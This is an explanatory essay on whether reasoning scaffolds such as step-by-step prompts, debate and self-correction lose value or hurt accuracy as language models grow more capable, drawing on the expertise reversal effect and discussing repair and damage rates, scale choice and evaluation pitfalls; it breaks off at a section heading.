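# Whether reasoning scaffolds stop helping or start hurting as AI models grow more capable

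## What scaffolds are, and why guidance can hurt human experts

Language models are AI systems that read and produce text. When people use them for difficult work, they usually add instructions, examples, lists of rules, programs that run the model several times, or a second model that reviews the answers. Much of this help dates from when models were weaker, and it may not suit newer ones.

Suppose a developer wants a language model to solve arithmetic word problems. Given only the problems, the model gets 60 out of 100 right. The developer adds a sentence to the prompt (the text that the model receives) asking the model to write out each step before answering, and the score rises to 80. A year later the developer switches to a stronger model, which would score 95 without that sentence, but keeps the sentence in the prompt. The developer can't tell from the earlier improvement whether the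 sentence will now raise the score to 97, leave it at 95 while making every answer longer and more expensive, or lower it to 92.

The added sentence is a *scaffold*, meaning any structure that people add around a model to improve its output without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to store what the model learns. Prompts, rules, loops, tools, reviewers and checks all count. The *bare model* is the same model doing the same task without the scaffold, and the *gain* is accuracy with the scaffold minus accuracy of the bare model. In the example, the gain was 20 percentage points on the old model and might be as low as minus 3 on the new one. *Fading* means that the gain shrinks towards zero as models improve, and *reversal* means that it goes from positive on weaker models to negative on stronger ones.

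A *step-by-step prompt* is an instruction, or a set of examples, that makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers usually call this chain-of-thought prompting. A *reasoning model* is one that developers have trained to reason at length before answering without being asked, so a prompt asking it to do so seems largely unnecessary. An *agent* is a model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, reads the result, and picks its next action.

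Educational psychologists use the term *expertise reversal effect* for guidance that helps novices but doesn't help, or even harms, people who know the subject. In *The expertise reversal effect*, Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) reviewed experiments in which techniques that worked very well with inexperienced learners stopped working, and sometimes backfired, as learners gained experience. Researchers have since applied the idea to prompts for language models. Whether the effect extends to models depends a good deal on why it happens in people.

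### Working memory and what experts already know

The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory. Working memory, the part of the mind that holds whatever a person is attending to, can keep only a few new items at once, and only briefly. Long-term memory has no comparable limit, and it stores knowledge as schemas, patterns that let a person treat many details as one item. An electrician looking at a wiring diagram sees a handful of familiar circuits, while a beginner sees dozens of lines and symbols. The diagram therefore takes up far less of the electrician's working memory, even if both people have the same capacity.

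Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, argues that schemas direct attention and indicate the next step, as well as saving space. A beginner without them has to try one operation after another and check whether each helped, which uses up the working memory needed for learning. Instruction can substitute for the missing schema by explaining exactly what to do. This is the standard explanation for the *worked-example effect*, in which beginners who study problems with full solutions tend to learn more than beginners who spend the time solving similar problems themselves.

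The same worked solution can hinder someone who already has the schema. The steps contain nothing new, but the reader has to go through them to find that out, then compare each one with a method they already know. Experts skip steps, and their more refined way of seeing a problem may conflict with the one in the teaching material. Cognitive load theorists call the effort of reconciling the two *extraneous load*, mental work that comes from the way the material is taught and contributes nothing to learning. *Intrinsic load* comes from the difficulty of the subject for that particular person. Teaching methods based on the theory try to cut extraneous load, but, as the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out, whether a method succeeds depends on what the learner already knows.

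This explanation combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that experts gain nothing from guidance that duplicates what they know, which alone would make the benefit of guidance fade but not reverse. For guidance to hurt experts, the second claim must also hold: they cannot avoid processing the guidance, and doing so hinders them.

### Apprentices and cutting-speed charts

One of the original experiments illustrates both claims. In *Incorporating learner experience into the design of multimedia instruction* (Kalyuga et al., 2000), inexperienced trade apprentices had to learn to use a cutting-speed nomogram, a chart machinists use to work out how many revolutions per minute to set on a drill or lathe. Each apprentice received the chart with written explanations, spoken explanations, both, or neither. Spoken explanations worked better than written ones, presumably because the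 apprentices could listen while looking at the chart.

The most important comparison in *When using sound with a text or picture is not beneficial* (Kalyuga, 2000) is between a chart with spoken commentary and the chart alone, over three stages. In the first stage, apprentices in the spoken group clicked through a list of steps on screen and heard a commentary on each through headphones, while animations and highlights marked the relevant parts of the chart. For a bronze workpiece, for example, the commentary told them to find the range of cutting speeds in a table and then the diagonal line for the lowest available speed in that range. The chart-only group had no commentary or animations. Everyone then took a multiple-choice test and rated how difficult the instructions had been.

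Novices with only the chart did very badly and found it difficult. The researchers then put all the apprentices through intensive computer-based practice, compared the formats again, and found no significant difference. In a third comparison, after still more practice, apprentices with the chart alone scored higher than those with the voice and rated their materials as easier to process.

In his later review Kalyuga puts numbers on the change, using *effect sizes*. An effect size of this kind, usually written *d*, is the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

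*d* = (average with more support − average with less support) / standard deviation

The narrated chart had an effect size of 1.18 for novices and −0.62 for more experienced learners in the same trade. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be a lead of about 18 points for the novices and a deficit of about 9 for the experienced learners.

By the final comparison the apprentices had more experience, but the researchers had also changed the narration. It now started as soon as the chart appeared and ran without a break, and both groups saw their materials for the 45 seconds it took. This made the narration much harder to ignore. Kalyuga thinks unavoidable narration is what interferes with experienced learners, and he advises letting them switch it off. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment does not show that experience alone turns help into harm. At the second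 stage, when the apprentices already had considerable practice, the narration had stopped helping but did not hurt.

Other experiments fall on both sides of that line. The table lists some of the effect sizes from Kalyuga's review, where a positive number means the format with more support did better.

| Format with more support, against format with less | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
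| Wiring diagram with embedded text, against diagram alone (fault-finding test) | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Worked examples, against problem solving (programs for relay circuits) | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Worked examples, against problem solving (equations for relay circuits) | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Worked examples, against exploration (equations for relay circuits) | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Worked examples, against exploration (using a database program) | 0.91 | −0.31 |

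The wiring-diagram study appears to show a large, full reversal. The benefit of worked examples for relay-circuit programs faded but did not reverse. The trainees in the third row already knew something about the subject when the experiment began, and worked examples gave them no advantage even then. In the database study, the effect size for the more knowledgeable students is negative, but the researchers found no difference between the two kinds of instruction for that group, so a slightly negative effect size may be noise around zero.

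A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled 60 studies of the expertise reversal effect, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, they found that high support had an average effect of *d* = 0.505 for learners with little prior knowledge and *d* = −0.428 for learners with a lot. If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with high support would score above about 69% of novices with little support, while the average knowledgeable learner with little support would score above about two thirds of those with high support. These effects are moderate, and much smaller than those in some of the early experiments, but they rest on far more evidence and still show high support helping novices and hurting knowledgeable learners. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages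 and the humanities. Few of the studies involved primary schools.

### Disputes over the effect and its cause

On this evidence, it is fairly certain that guidance suits novices better than experts, but less certain why. In 1996, McNamara and colleagues gave readers a science text in two versions, one that explained how the ideas connected and one that left readers to work out the connections. On questions that required inference or problem solving, readers who knew little did better with the fuller text, while readers who knew a lot did better with the sparse one. The fuller text helped everyone on questions that only required them to reproduce what the text had stated. Cognitive load theorists would attribute the experts' worse results with the fuller text to too much mental work, whereas McNamara and colleagues attributed them to too little. They concluded that overly explicit writing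 "prevents the audience from actively processing what we have to say" (quoted in Editing Research's *How less clarity could improve active processing*, 2022).

Kalyuga replies that in comparable experiments experts rated the sparse materials as less demanding, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they learned more because they were working harder. People's ratings of their own mental effort are weak evidence, however. Firmer evidence comes from experiments by Yeung and colleagues, who printed definitions of difficult words either directly above the words or in a glossary at the end. Children of about ten understood the text better with the definitions above the words, while university students did better with the glossary. The researchers also measured how long students spent consulting definitions, and Kalyuga interprets those times as support for the view that the university students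 were spending effort on material they did not need. The two explanations are compatible, and both may be right for different tasks.

Motivation may also help explain why guidance can hurt experts. Learning & the Brain mentions self-determination theory, which holds that people learn better when they feel competent, connected to others and free to act. Heavy support may make novices feel more competent but make knowledgeable students feel restricted. Bored students could get the same test scores as overloaded ones, so scores alone may not show which explanation is right.

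Another criticism is that most of the studies compare people who already differ in knowledge, and such people are likely to differ in age, ability and interest as well. Rey and Fischer (2013), in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, accept that many studies support the effect but point out a lack of tests that induce expertise experimentally. The apprentice studies partly fill this gap. They train the same people from novice level upwards, which rules out the possibility that the experts were simply brighter to begin with. But all the apprentices received the same training, so the studies can't separate the effects of becoming more skilled from those of growing older or getting tired of nomograms.

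The word "expert" also has a narrower meaning here than usual. Kalyuga uses it for fluency in one specific class of tasks, and remarks that preschool children can be experts at paper folding. In one of the experiments he reviews, on coordinate geometry, the researchers split a group of high-school students at the median of a pretest and treated the upper half as the more knowledgeable learners. Knowledge and support both come in degrees, so averages for a "low" and a "high" group don't show the point at which a particular learner would do better without help.

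Learners who know more can still benefit from support. Lee and colleagues gave middle-school students a computer simulation of how gases behave, showing temperature, pressure and volume either as words and numbers or with added pictures, such as a burner for temperature. When the material involved two of the quantities at a time, the pictures helped students with little science knowledge (*d* = 1.60) and hurt those with more (*d* = −1.39). When all three varied together, the pictures helped both groups. The students with more knowledge were still experts relative to their classmates, but the harder task required more than they knew.

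### How much of this applies to language models

The most serious difference between the apprentices and the developer's language model is what the score measures. The apprentices took a test after the instruction, so their scores reflect what they had learned from it. A scaffold, by definition, does not change the model's weights, so the model learns nothing lasting from it. The developer measures performance while the help is still in place. The human parallel would be testing machinists as they set a lathe with the voice still talking in their headphones, which most of the expertise reversal studies did not do.

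Prior knowledge can predict how well people perform without predicting how much they learn. *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that measured people's knowledge before and after learning. Prior knowledge had a correlation of .534 with later test scores, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with how much people *gained* was −.059, which is close to zero. This result is not about guidance, but it is a reason not to assume that a pattern in what people learn will also appear in how well people or AI models perform.

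The mechanism also differs because a language model has no working memory of the human kind. It takes in the prompt as a body of text, and it does not lose an instruction at the top after a few seconds because six others followed it. Very long prompts may cause problems of their own, but showing this would require evidence from models, not a theory about the handful of items that people can hold in mind. McNamara's explanation, that explicit guidance deprives experts of useful practice, applies even less, since a model with fixed weights would not learn from the practice anyway. Explanations based on boredom do not apply to models either.

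Guidance can also conflict with an expert's own method, and this problem could still apply to models. An expert whose method differs from the one on the page has to deal with both. Similarly, a prompt could prescribe one method to a model that would reach the right answer by another. Because developers train models to follow instructions, the model may well follow a poor instruction. Guidance could then hurt the model even without overloading it. The human evidence only suggests that this is possible, and experiments on models have to establish whether it happens.

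Expertise is harder to define for models than for the apprentices, who became more expert by practising reading one kind of chart. A "more capable" model may be larger, newer or trained differently, and these changes do not always come together. A model of the same size with extra training in reasoning may need no step-by-step prompt, while a larger model without that training may still benefit from one. A model with more training in following instructions may be more vulnerable to a bad rule than a weaker model that half ignores it. On Kalyuga's narrow definition, the closest equivalent to expertise is the model's accuracy on the particular kind of task without a scaffold, and its release date or overall ranking is a poor substitute.

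If expertise is understood in that way, some expectations carry over to AI models. The gain from a scaffold should depend on the match between model and task, so the same model might need help with tax law and do better without it in algebra. Scaffolds that supply what the model already does on its own should gradually stop helping. They should start to hurt only where they impose some added burden, and that burden should be greatest when the model cannot ignore the guidance, much as the narration hurt the apprentices once they could no longer avoid it. An optional hint should therefore be safer than a required procedure. On tasks that remain too hard for the model alone, scaffolds should keep helping however strong the model is in general, as the pictures kept helping the better science students.

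The expertise reversal effect concerns guidance that duplicates what the learner already knows, so the theory gives no reason to expect fading where a scaffold provides something that skill cannot replace. For example, the training data of a model that finished training months ago cannot include yesterday's transactions, so a tool that fetches them will not become redundant as the model gets better at reasoning. Instructions for adding up a column of figures may well become redundant.

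## How a scaffold's gain can shrink or turn negative, and how to measure it

Suppose the developer's new model scores 95 out of 100 without the step-by-step sentence and 92 with it. The sentence may have made three right answers wrong and fixed none, or it may have spoiled six and fixed three. The total is the same in both cases, but in the second the developer might want to keep the sentence for the kind of problem it fixes. It therefore makes sense to count fixed and spoiled answers separately.

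### Repair, damage and the crossing point

Let *p* be the accuracy of the bare model. The *repair rate*, *r*, is the share of tasks the bare model fails that it solves with the scaffold. The *damage rate*, *d*, is the share of tasks the bare model solves that it fails with the scaffold. (This *d* has nothing to do with the effect size *d* in the educational research.) The bare model fails a fraction 1 − *p* of the tasks, and repairing a share *r* of them adds (1 − *p*)*r* to its accuracy. It solves the remaining fraction *p*, and damaging a share *d* of those takes away *pd*. So

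gain = (1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) uses this identity for models that revise their own answers. But the identity only counts right and wrong answers, so it holds for any scaffold as long as every answer is one or the other. Rearranging it shows the gain is negative whenever *p* is greater than *r*/(*r* + *d*).

Suppose a scaffold repairs 30% of any model's failures and damages 5% of its successes. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without the scaffold, the scaffold repairs 15 of its 50 failures and damages 2.5 of its 50 successes, for a gain of 12.5 points. If a model solves 95, the scaffold repairs 1.5 of its 5 failures and damages 4.75 of its 95 successes, for a loss of 3.25 points. The gain is zero at an accuracy of 0.30/0.35, or about 86%, and negative above that.

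The scaffold fixes the same share of mistakes in both cases, but the stronger model makes fewer mistakes to fix and gives more right answers to spoil. With constant rates, the gain falls in a straight line as accuracy rises, from *r* for a model that gets everything wrong to −*d* for one that gets everything right. Any scaffold with a constant damage rate above zero will therefore start to hurt once the model is accurate enough.

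But the damage rate may not be constant. If it drops to 0.005 for the model at 95%, the scaffold still repairs 1.5 tasks but damages only about 0.5. The result is a gain of about 1 point instead of a loss, and with these rates the scaffold would hurt only models above 98% accuracy. At 95% accuracy, a model has 19 right answers for every wrong one, so a scaffold's repair rate must be 19 times its damage rate to break even. At 99%, it must be 99 times the damage rate.

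### The same threshold in repeated rounds

Some scaffolds repeat the same step. In a debate, for example, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. Proposition 3.2 of *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a framework for evaluating multi-agent systems, assumes that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with fixed probability *r* and a right agent becomes wrong with fixed probability *d*. If average accuracy is *p* before a round, the round changes it by (1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*, which lowers accuracy exactly when *p* is above *r*/(*r* + *d*).

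The proposition also implies that, as long as *r* + *d* is no more than 1, each round multiplies the distance from the threshold by 1 − *r* − *d*, which is 0.65 with the rates above. Agents that start at 50% go to 62.5% and then 70.6%, while agents that start at 95% go to 91.75% and then 89.6%. With more rounds, both approach the threshold of about 86%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same result for a single model that keeps revising its own answer. When they varied the starting accuracy, the final accuracy was the same, as the formula predicts.

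Fixed probabilities are a strong assumption for a debate, because agents influence each other. In exploratory runs with a small Llama model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each of five agents some different evidence and some shared evidence, with the shared evidence pointing to a wrong answer. An agent that had given this wrong answer abandoned it with probability 0.044 when all four peers had given it too, and with probability 0.630 when the peers' messages came from unrelated questions. The repair rate in a debate can therefore depend heavily on what the other agents have said, so a value measured on one set of questions may not apply to another.

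### How the two rates change as models improve

We can't use the identity to predict whether a scaffold will hurt a stronger model without knowing how *r* and *d* change with capability. A strong model's remaining mistakes may be hard to fix, which would lower *r* and make the reversal come sooner. But a strong model may also be better at ignoring bad advice, and the resulting drop in *d* would delay the reversal.

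There is some evidence that more capable models repair a smaller share of their mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) gave three models 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and asked each model to check the solutions it had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems and corrected 16.7% of its mistakes. GPT-3.5 solved 66% and corrected 27% of its mistakes, while Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and corrected 29%. However, DeepSeek made only 30 mistakes, so the 95% interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. The difference is much clearer after up to three rounds of checking and re-solving, when DeepSeek had corrected 20% of its mistakes, GPT-3.5 68% and Claude 3 Haiku 61%.

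Li explains this by proposing that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. Most of GPT-3.5's mistakes were calculation errors, while DeepSeek more often misread the problem or reasoned wrongly about it. The models classified their own errors, which weakens this evidence. Li also ran the correction step only on wrong answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether the step turns right answers into wrong ones.

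Chen and colleagues measured how often Qwen models of four sizes turned a right answer into a wrong one when asked to review their answers to three sets of questions. The two smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), did this on a median of 5.5% of questions. For the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, the median was 0.1%. The drop is large, but it comes from only four models. Four models can be divided into two pairs in three ways, so a perfect split between small and large had a one in three chance of arising at random. The researchers treat the result as a difference between these particular models.

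Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, counted the wrong answers that scaffolds corrected and the right answers that they made wrong. They had various models write scaffolds to help GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash answer 3,900 questions about what people in a described scene believe and want. The scaffolds were programs that sorted the questions by type, answered some by fixed rules, and sent the rest to the model with a tailored prompt. The best scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini corrected 1,717 answers and made 105 wrong. The best one for Gemini-3.5-flash corrected 772 and made 63 wrong.

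The bare models' scores on the four component tests suggest that GPT-5.4-mini could answer about 50% of the questions alone and Gemini-3.5-flash about 74%. That gives a repair rate of roughly 0.88 for the weaker model and 0.78 for the stronger one, and damage rates of about 0.054 and 0.022. The gain fell from 41 points with the weaker model to 18 with the stronger one. If only the bare accuracy had changed and both rates had stayed at the weaker model's values, the gain would still have fallen to between 18 and 19 points. Almost all of the decline is therefore what one would expect when a model has fewer mistakes to fix.

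This comparison is weakened because the two scaffolds were different programs, and the researchers singled them out as the best after seeing the results. The totals also don't show losses on individual tests. On MuMA-ToM, Gemini-3.5-flash scored 98% alone and an average of 96% with scaffolds. On Hi-ToM, it dropped from 82% to 77%, although GPT-5.4-mini gained 16 points. Lack of room for improvement can't fully explain Gemini's loss on Hi-ToM, because it scored only 82% alone. If the scaffolds corrected 30% of its wrong answers on that test, they must have spoiled more than 10% of its right ones.

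A developer can also lower the damage rate deliberately. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers an outside check, such as a program that runs tests on code, which accepts or rejects each change. Suppose again that the repair rate is 0.30, the damage rate is 0.05 and the model is 95% accurate. If the check accepts every good change, the scaffold still raises accuracy as long as the check accepts fewer than about 32% of the bad ones. Chen and colleagues analyse a method that uses fewer resources, in which the model revises only the answers it has little confidence in. With the same rates, this raises accuracy only if the model revises wrong answers at more than 3.2 times the rate of right ones.

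### Answers that the grading program cannot read

Repair and damage rates can also be wrong because of how answers are graded. A grading program usually looks for the answer in a fixed place, such as after a marker at the end of the text. If the model reaches its output limit before that point, or copies a placeholder from the instructions, the program finds no answer and counts a failure.

Chen and colleagues found that a program's failure to find the answer in a model's output could reverse the apparent effect of a scaffold. Their original prompts often led models to write long revisions that broke off before the answer. With these prompts, revising seemed to lower the 4-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score by 6.8 points. With clearer prompts and a higher output limit, it seemed to raise the score by 1 point. Nearly all of the change came from whether the program could find an answer,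 and hardly any from the model changing its answer.

The largest apparent gain in their main experiment was 14.5 points, for the 9-billion-parameter model on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Questions with a readable answer both before and after the revision contributed only 0.8 points of it. When the researchers forced the reasoning the model had already written to end in a valid option letter, the gain came to 5.3 points, so some of the improvement may have been real. Readable answers are useful to anyone whose software has to process them, but a stricter output format would produce them without a second round of reasoning. If a study doesn't report unreadable answers separately, a gain that came only from giving the model another chance to finish may be mistaken for better reasoning.

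### Fading depends on the scale

Percentage points are the natural way to report a gain, but they compress differences near 0% and 100%, so statisticians often use log-odds instead. If *p* is the probability of a right answer, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds and have no upper or lower limit. A scaffold that adds 0.5 to a model's log-odds multiplies its odds by about 1.65. The table shows the gain in percentage points from such a scaffold, next to the gains from the two scaffolds with fixed repair and damage rates.

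| Bare accuracy | *r* = 0.30, *d* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.30, *d* = 0.005 | Constant +0.5 in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +28.25 | +28.48 | +2.98 |
| 50% | +12.50 | +14.75 | +12.25 |
| 95% | −3.25 | +1.03 | +1.91 |

In the last column, the effect is the same for every model in log-odds. A researcher who tested models that score 50% and 95% without the scaffold would report that the gain fell from 12 points to 2, while one who tested models at 5% and 50% would report that scaffolds help stronger models more. The same effect removes 3% of the bare model's failures at 5%, about 24% at 50% and 38% at 95%, so by that measure the scaffold becomes more useful as models improve. A developer who pays for each answer may care most about points, while an operator for whom each failure is a serious problem may care more about the share of failures removed.

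A constant effect in log-odds never reverses, however close the model gets to 100% accuracy. Changing the scale can't change the sign of a gain, because a higher accuracy is higher on all of these scales. A claim that a gain reverses is therefore more robust than a claim that it fades. Someone who claims that a gain fades has to specify the scale and should ideally check more than one.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) measured scaffold effects on the log-odds scale, using questions that AI assistants need tools to answer. The researchers had committed in advance to testing whether the scaffold's effect depended on the model, and had predicted larger effects for less capable models, but they found the opposite. For Opus, the most capable Anthropic model in the experiment, two structured scaffolds raised the log-odds of success by 1.20 and 1.29 over the reference scaffold, and most other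 models gained less. In percentage points, the largest gap between scaffolds was 28 for Opus and a comparable gap for the weaker Haiku was 26, so someone looking only at those two numbers could easily conclude that capability made little difference.

### How noise can look like fading

Researchers often test whether a scaffold's gain shrinks as models grow more capable by plotting each model's gain against its accuracy without the scaffold and fitting a line. Yang and Shi (2026) prove in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that this line tends to slope downward even when capability has no effect on the gain.

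Suppose two models would each average 60% over many tests without a scaffold and 70% with one. On one test without the scaffold, the first model gets lucky and scores 65%, while the second is unlucky and scores 55%. If both then score 70% with the scaffold, the first appears to gain 5 points and the second 15. This difference is due entirely to luck in the scores without the scaffold. Because the researcher uses that score to measure capability and also subtracts it to calculate the gain, a lucky score makes a model look both stronger and less helped by the scaffold.

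Yang and Shi write a model's measured bare accuracy as *a* + *e*, where *a* is its true ability and *e* is measurement error. The measured gain is then *g* + β*a* + *u* − *e*. Here *g* is a constant, β is the real effect of ability on the gain, and *u* is a further error, mostly from the scaffolded run. If these errors are independent of ability and of each other, the fitted slope approaches

λβ − (1 − λ), where λ = variance of *a* / (variance of *a* + variance of *e*)

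Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for true ability across models and 5 points for measurement error. An error of that size is about what a 100-question test gives for a model that gets half the questions right. Then λ is 100/125, or 0.8. If ability has no effect on the gain, β is zero but the slope is still −0.2, so a model that scores 10 points higher without the scaffold will seem to gain 2 points less from it. Running both versions on the same tasks makes this false slope smaller, because some of the luck affects both scores and cancels out, but it doesn't generally remove it.

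Their remedy is to measure capability on other tasks. In a study of customer-service agents for airlines, shops and telecom companies, for instance, they compare each model's gain on the airline tasks with its accuracy without the scaffold on the shop and telecom tasks. Luck on the airline tasks can't affect that accuracy. The slope now approaches λ′β, where λ′ is the corresponding ratio for the new measure and lies between 0 and 1. Noise can therefore make a real decline look smaller, but it can't create one. If the true slope were −0.3 and the noise were as above, the usual method would give −0.44 and the new one −0.24.

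Yang and Shi also tested the methods on simulated data with 18 combinations of model and task area. When capability had no real effect, the usual regression wrongly found a decline in 20% of the simulations, compared with 7% for the measure from other tasks. When the true slope was −0.3, that measure detected it 94% of the time. It assumes that a model's strength in one area is a good guide to its strength in another. In their actual experiment this was often untrue, and the slope was too uncertain to show whether the gain declined.

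The lemma matters most for small tests. Qian and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between the gain from a scaffold and the room for improvement, measured as 1 minus the bare accuracy on the same test. The lemma applies to this comparison, but the false slope would be only about −0.01 because each test had at least 600 questions and the bare scores ranged from 41% to 98%. The ceiling still affects the result, since a model at 98% can't gain more than 2 points, and no independent measure of capability can remove that effect.

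### What to compare the scaffold with

Comparing a scaffolded model with the bare model shows whether the scaffold helps, but not whether the gain comes from the scaffold's structure or just from the extra computing it uses. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, a three-round debate among five copies of a model used as much text as about 22 independent answers. A vote over 22 such answers is therefore a fairer baseline for that debate than the bare model.

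The choice of comparison can change the sign of the result. In one study in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of published work, debate was 4.5 points better than a single answer from the bare model but 3.1 points worse than a vote over five answers, which made it a poor use of computing. If a researcher compared debate with a single answer for older models and with the vote for newer ones, debate would seem to go from helping to hurting even if nothing about it had changed.

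It is hard to give two methods exactly the same amount of computing, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that this often isn't necessary. A researcher can show that a scaffold adds something beyond extra computing if it beats a competitor that uses at least as much. To show that it adds nothing, it is enough to find a competitor that does at least as well with no more computing. A placebo can also help. For example, replacing the messages in a debate with messages of similar length from unrelated questions tests whether the agents benefit from the messages' content.

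Comparing two scaffolds only with each other doesn't show how much either one improves on the bare model. If a complex scaffold beats a simple one by 10 points on a weak model and by 2 on a strong one, the complex scaffold may have become less useful, or the simple one may have become more useful.

### What makes the stronger model stronger

The stronger model in a comparison usually differs from the weaker one in several ways. Li's three models came from three companies, and any of many differences in training could explain why DeepSeek corrected fewer of its mistakes. Chen and colleagues used one family of models for their main comparison and turned off their mode for reasoning at length before answering. This comes closer to isolating size, but with only one model at each size, it can't separate the effect of size from the peculiarities of each model. To isolate the effect of reasoning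 training, researchers would need models of the same size with and without it.

A scaffold's effect is also harder to measure for agents, because developers tend to release new scaffolds along with new models. *CurveShift* (2026) gives an example from METR, an organisation that tests how well agents carry out long tasks. On the hardest tasks, only one scaffold was used with both the older and the newer generation of models, and the only newer model tested with it isn't a reasoning model. Those results can't show how much of the progress comes from the models and how much from the scaffolds. *CurveShift* uses programming problems that models solve without a scaffold to establish that at least part of it comes from the models. Measuring how a scaffold's effect changes also requires running the old scaffolds on the new models and the new scaffolds on the old ones.

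### Chance, pairing and the choice of tasks

Many tests are too small to detect the effects at issue. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, as an example. If two models each solve about half the problems and their scores are treated as independent, the scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, because some problems are hard for both models and that part of the noise cancels. Also averaging over many attempts at each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

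The same method suits scaffolds, since the bare model and the scaffolded model can attempt identical tasks. Only tasks where one succeeds and the other fails show a difference between them. McNemar's test, which Qian and colleagues used, checks whether the numbers of fixed and broken answers differ by more than chance would explain. With 1,717 fixed and 105 broken, chance is not a plausible explanation. In the example with a 95% accurate model and a loss of 3.25 points, a researcher would need around 450 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss from one attempt at each. Estimating the repair rate is harder still, because the bare model would fail only about 22 of those tasks.

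Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so some answers change for reasons unrelated to the scaffold. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks, and a researcher adds a scaffold that has no effect. The model fails about 100 tasks without the scaffold and solves about 90 of those with it. It also fails about 90 of the 900 it had solved. The measured repair rate is 0.90 and the damage rate is 0.10, although the measured gain over all the tasks is zero, as it should be. The researcher could detect this by running the model a second time without the scaffold, which would produce the same rates.

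The errors cancel only if the researcher keeps all the tasks. If the researcher looked at the first results and studied only the 100 failures, the useless scaffold would appear to raise accuracy from 0% to 90%, while studying only the successes would make it look harmful. The bias is less obvious, but still present, if the researcher picks tasks on which a large model did worse than a small one and then reports that a new prompt helps the large model. One study of telling models to keep their answers short, for example, concentrated on selected tasks. To study tasks of a certain kind, a researcher can choose them from one set of runs and then measure everything again, including the bare model, in fresh runs.

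### A convincing test of reversal

To demonstrate a reversal, researchers have to show that the same scaffold, unchanged, helps a weaker model and hurts a stronger one on the same tasks, with a confidence interval for each effect that excludes zero. A significant difference between the two gains isn't enough, because a drop from 12 points to 2 could also be significant, even though the scaffold still helps the stronger model.

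Researchers have to test each model without the scaffold as well as with it, run every task several times and count unreadable answers separately. Testing several models of different sizes from one family would show whether any trend is more than a difference between two products, and comparing two models that differ only in reasoning training would help to explain it. Researchers should also fix the tasks, the scale and the rules for leaving out data before they see any scores. Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance and published a dated log of every change to it.

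Some of the tasks should be hard enough that the stronger model, working alone, scores about as low as the weaker model does on the easier ones. If the scaffold hurts the stronger model on the easy tasks but helps it on the hard ones, the loss is probably because the model made few mistakes on the easy tasks for the scaffold to fix. If the scaffold also hurts on the hard tasks, where the model makes plenty of mistakes, a shortage of mistakes can't be the reason, and the scaffold is probably interfering with work the model does better alone.

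## Step-by-step prompts and worked examples

The step-by-step prompt is one of the oldest scaffolds for language models, and its early results look like the opposite of the expertise reversal effect. In 2022 it slightly hurt small models on hard arithmetic problems and greatly helped the largest ones. It became less useful later, as developers trained models to reason without being told to.

### Why writing out the steps helps

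A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and does a limited amount of computation before each one. If it starts with the final answer, it must do all the arithmetic before it writes anything. Writing the steps first lets it read each intermediate result when producing the tokens that follow. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that answered immediately gave 27. When its prompt included a worked solution to another problem, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and reached the correct answer, 3 + 6 = 9.

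Extra text could also help by giving the model more computation or bringing up relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested both possibilities on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. It solved 6.5% of the GSM8K word problems when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots gave 6.4%, and putting the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%. So the improvement depended on what the steps contained and on their coming before the answer.

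The instruction itself may have some effect on newer models. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) proposes telling models to answer immediately and then justify the answer, and suggests that this improves models that don't reason beforehand. The justification comes too late to change the answer, so any improvement would have to come from the wording of the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the LaMDA result, although LaMDA learned the answer-first order from examples, and newer models have had much more training in following instructions.

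In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined which part of a model's work improves when it reasons step by step. They had models turn maths and logic problems into a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and then either state the result directly, work through the plan step by step, or pass it to software that runs it. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the gain. Working through the plan helped much more, and in most settings running it with software did better still. The steps seem to help mainly with carrying out and keeping track of a calculation, so they should matter less to a model that has a calculator or can do the calculation without writing it down.

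### A gain that grew with model size

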